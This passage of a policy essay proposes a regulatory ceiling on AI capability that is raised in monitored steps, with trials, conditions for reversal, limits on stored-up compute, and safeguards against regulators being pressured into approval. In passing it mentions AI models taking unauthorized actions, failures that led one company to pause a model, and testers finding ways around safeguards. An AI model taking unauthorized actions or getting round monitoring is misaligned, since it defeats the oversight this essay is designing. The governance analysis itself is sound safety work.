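| Stage | What the developer may do | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Keep using models below the old ceiling | The official accepts the case for a new limit |
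| Training | Train one model up to the new limit on isolated computers | Outside tests agree with the developer's forecasts |
| Six-month trial | Let selected customers use the model under monitoring | Failures stay below rates agreed in advance |
| Confirmation | Use the model more widely and apply for another increase | Failure rates remain low |

The size of the step depends on the safety margin and on how accurately testers can measure. Suppose the ceiling is ten points below the dangerous level on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). A score can be wrong by about three points, so testers might not distinguish a two-point step from no change at all. A five-point step would be measurable, but it would use up half the margin. A second five-point step would reach the estimated dangerous level, so the developer would first need evidence that the true level was higher, or a strong safety case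 that did not depend on inability.

The best open-weight models have recently gained about five points every four and a half months. If each five-point increase in the ceiling required a two-month application and a six-month trial, the ceiling could rise by at most 7.5 points a year, a little over half that pace. This leaves out training time, so the real increase would be slower.

The trial has to be long enough to reveal rare failures. Suppose the previous model took 10 unauthorized actions per million tasks and the new one takes 20. After a million tasks with each model, the difference could still be due to chance, but after three million it would be clear. A popular model might do that many tasks in days, but six months would give people time to notice problems that appear more slowly and to test the model on projects that last for weeks.

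The trial should also serve as a waiting period, with the model kept out of AI research.

### Lowering it again

Approval should expire at the end of the trial unless the official renews it, so that inaction by a divided or overworked agency would lower the ceiling. The FAA's rolling 12-month average has a similar advantage, because an aircraft's good record from years ago no longer counts.

Some events should send the ceiling back down immediately, without waiting for a full review:

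- The model causes serious unauthorized harm, or small failures exceed the agreed rate.
- Outside testers find a reliable way around a safeguard that the approval depended on.
- Monitoring misses too many planted incidents.
- Someone steals the weights.
- New software or training methods raise the model's ability above the limit.

OpenAI has already made a reversal like this on a small scale. When employees discovered the new failures in its long-running model, the company paused their access. It wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole tasks and gave users more control before restoring limited access. This was easy because few people were using the model. To make a reversal easier during a trial, a developer should keep its previous model available so that customers can return to it.

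Lowering the ceiling after a theft would not recover the stolen weights, though it would stop the developer from going further until it had improved its security. Public release is equally irreversible, so developers should not release the weights of a model on trial. They should also limit how many answers any customer can collect, to make distillation harder.

### Stored-up computing power

Companies can keep buying chips and finding better algorithms while a ceiling is in place. Suppose the ceiling holds for two years, and each year a developer's computing power grows 2.8-fold and its algorithms become three times as efficient. The developer's effective compute, the product of the two, would grow 8.4-fold a year, or about 70-fold in total. If the government then removed the ceiling all at once, the next training run could be a far larger jump than any the regulator had evidence about.

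Raising the ceiling in steps prevents this but does not get rid of the backlog. If every step allowed three times as much effective compute and the regulator approved two steps a year, the limit would rise ninefold a year, barely faster than the developer's resources would grow. The backlog would take about 60 years to clear, and a government that lost patience at any time could release most of it at once.

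Slowing algorithmic research would make the backlog much smaller. If a cap on research compute slowed algorithmic improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the backlog after two years would be about 18-fold, and the same steps would clear it in under four years. Companies might also buy fewer chips if they expected the ceiling to last, which would reduce the backlog further.

The regulator should therefore limit each training run even after it approves stronger models. It could also require companies to commit most of their new chips to serving customers, although companies could quickly switch those chips back to training if the rule ended. It is safest to plan for this before the ceiling takes effect, when companies have not yet built data centers that they can pay for only by training much larger models.

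### Pressure to approve

Every month of delay would cost developers money, and patients waiting for treatments could reasonably complain. Nobody could point to a catastrophe that the ceiling had prevented. Officials would therefore face much more pressure to approve an unsafe model than to reject a safe one.

Repeated applications increase the risk of approving an unsafe model. If reviewers wrongly accept an unsafe model 5% of the time and each decision is independent, a developer that submits one five times has a 23% chance of approval (1 − 0.95⁵). Regulators should reconsider a rejected application only if the developer has changed the model or produced new evidence, and they should set the pass marks before seeing the results.

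The agency could also test its reviewers by occasionally giving a team an application based on a model with a planted flaw, without telling the team which application it was. If the team approved it, the agency would know that its process was too lenient. These tests would be expensive, and reviewers might learn to recognize them. But they would let the agency measure how often reviewers approve unsafe models without waiting for a real mistake.
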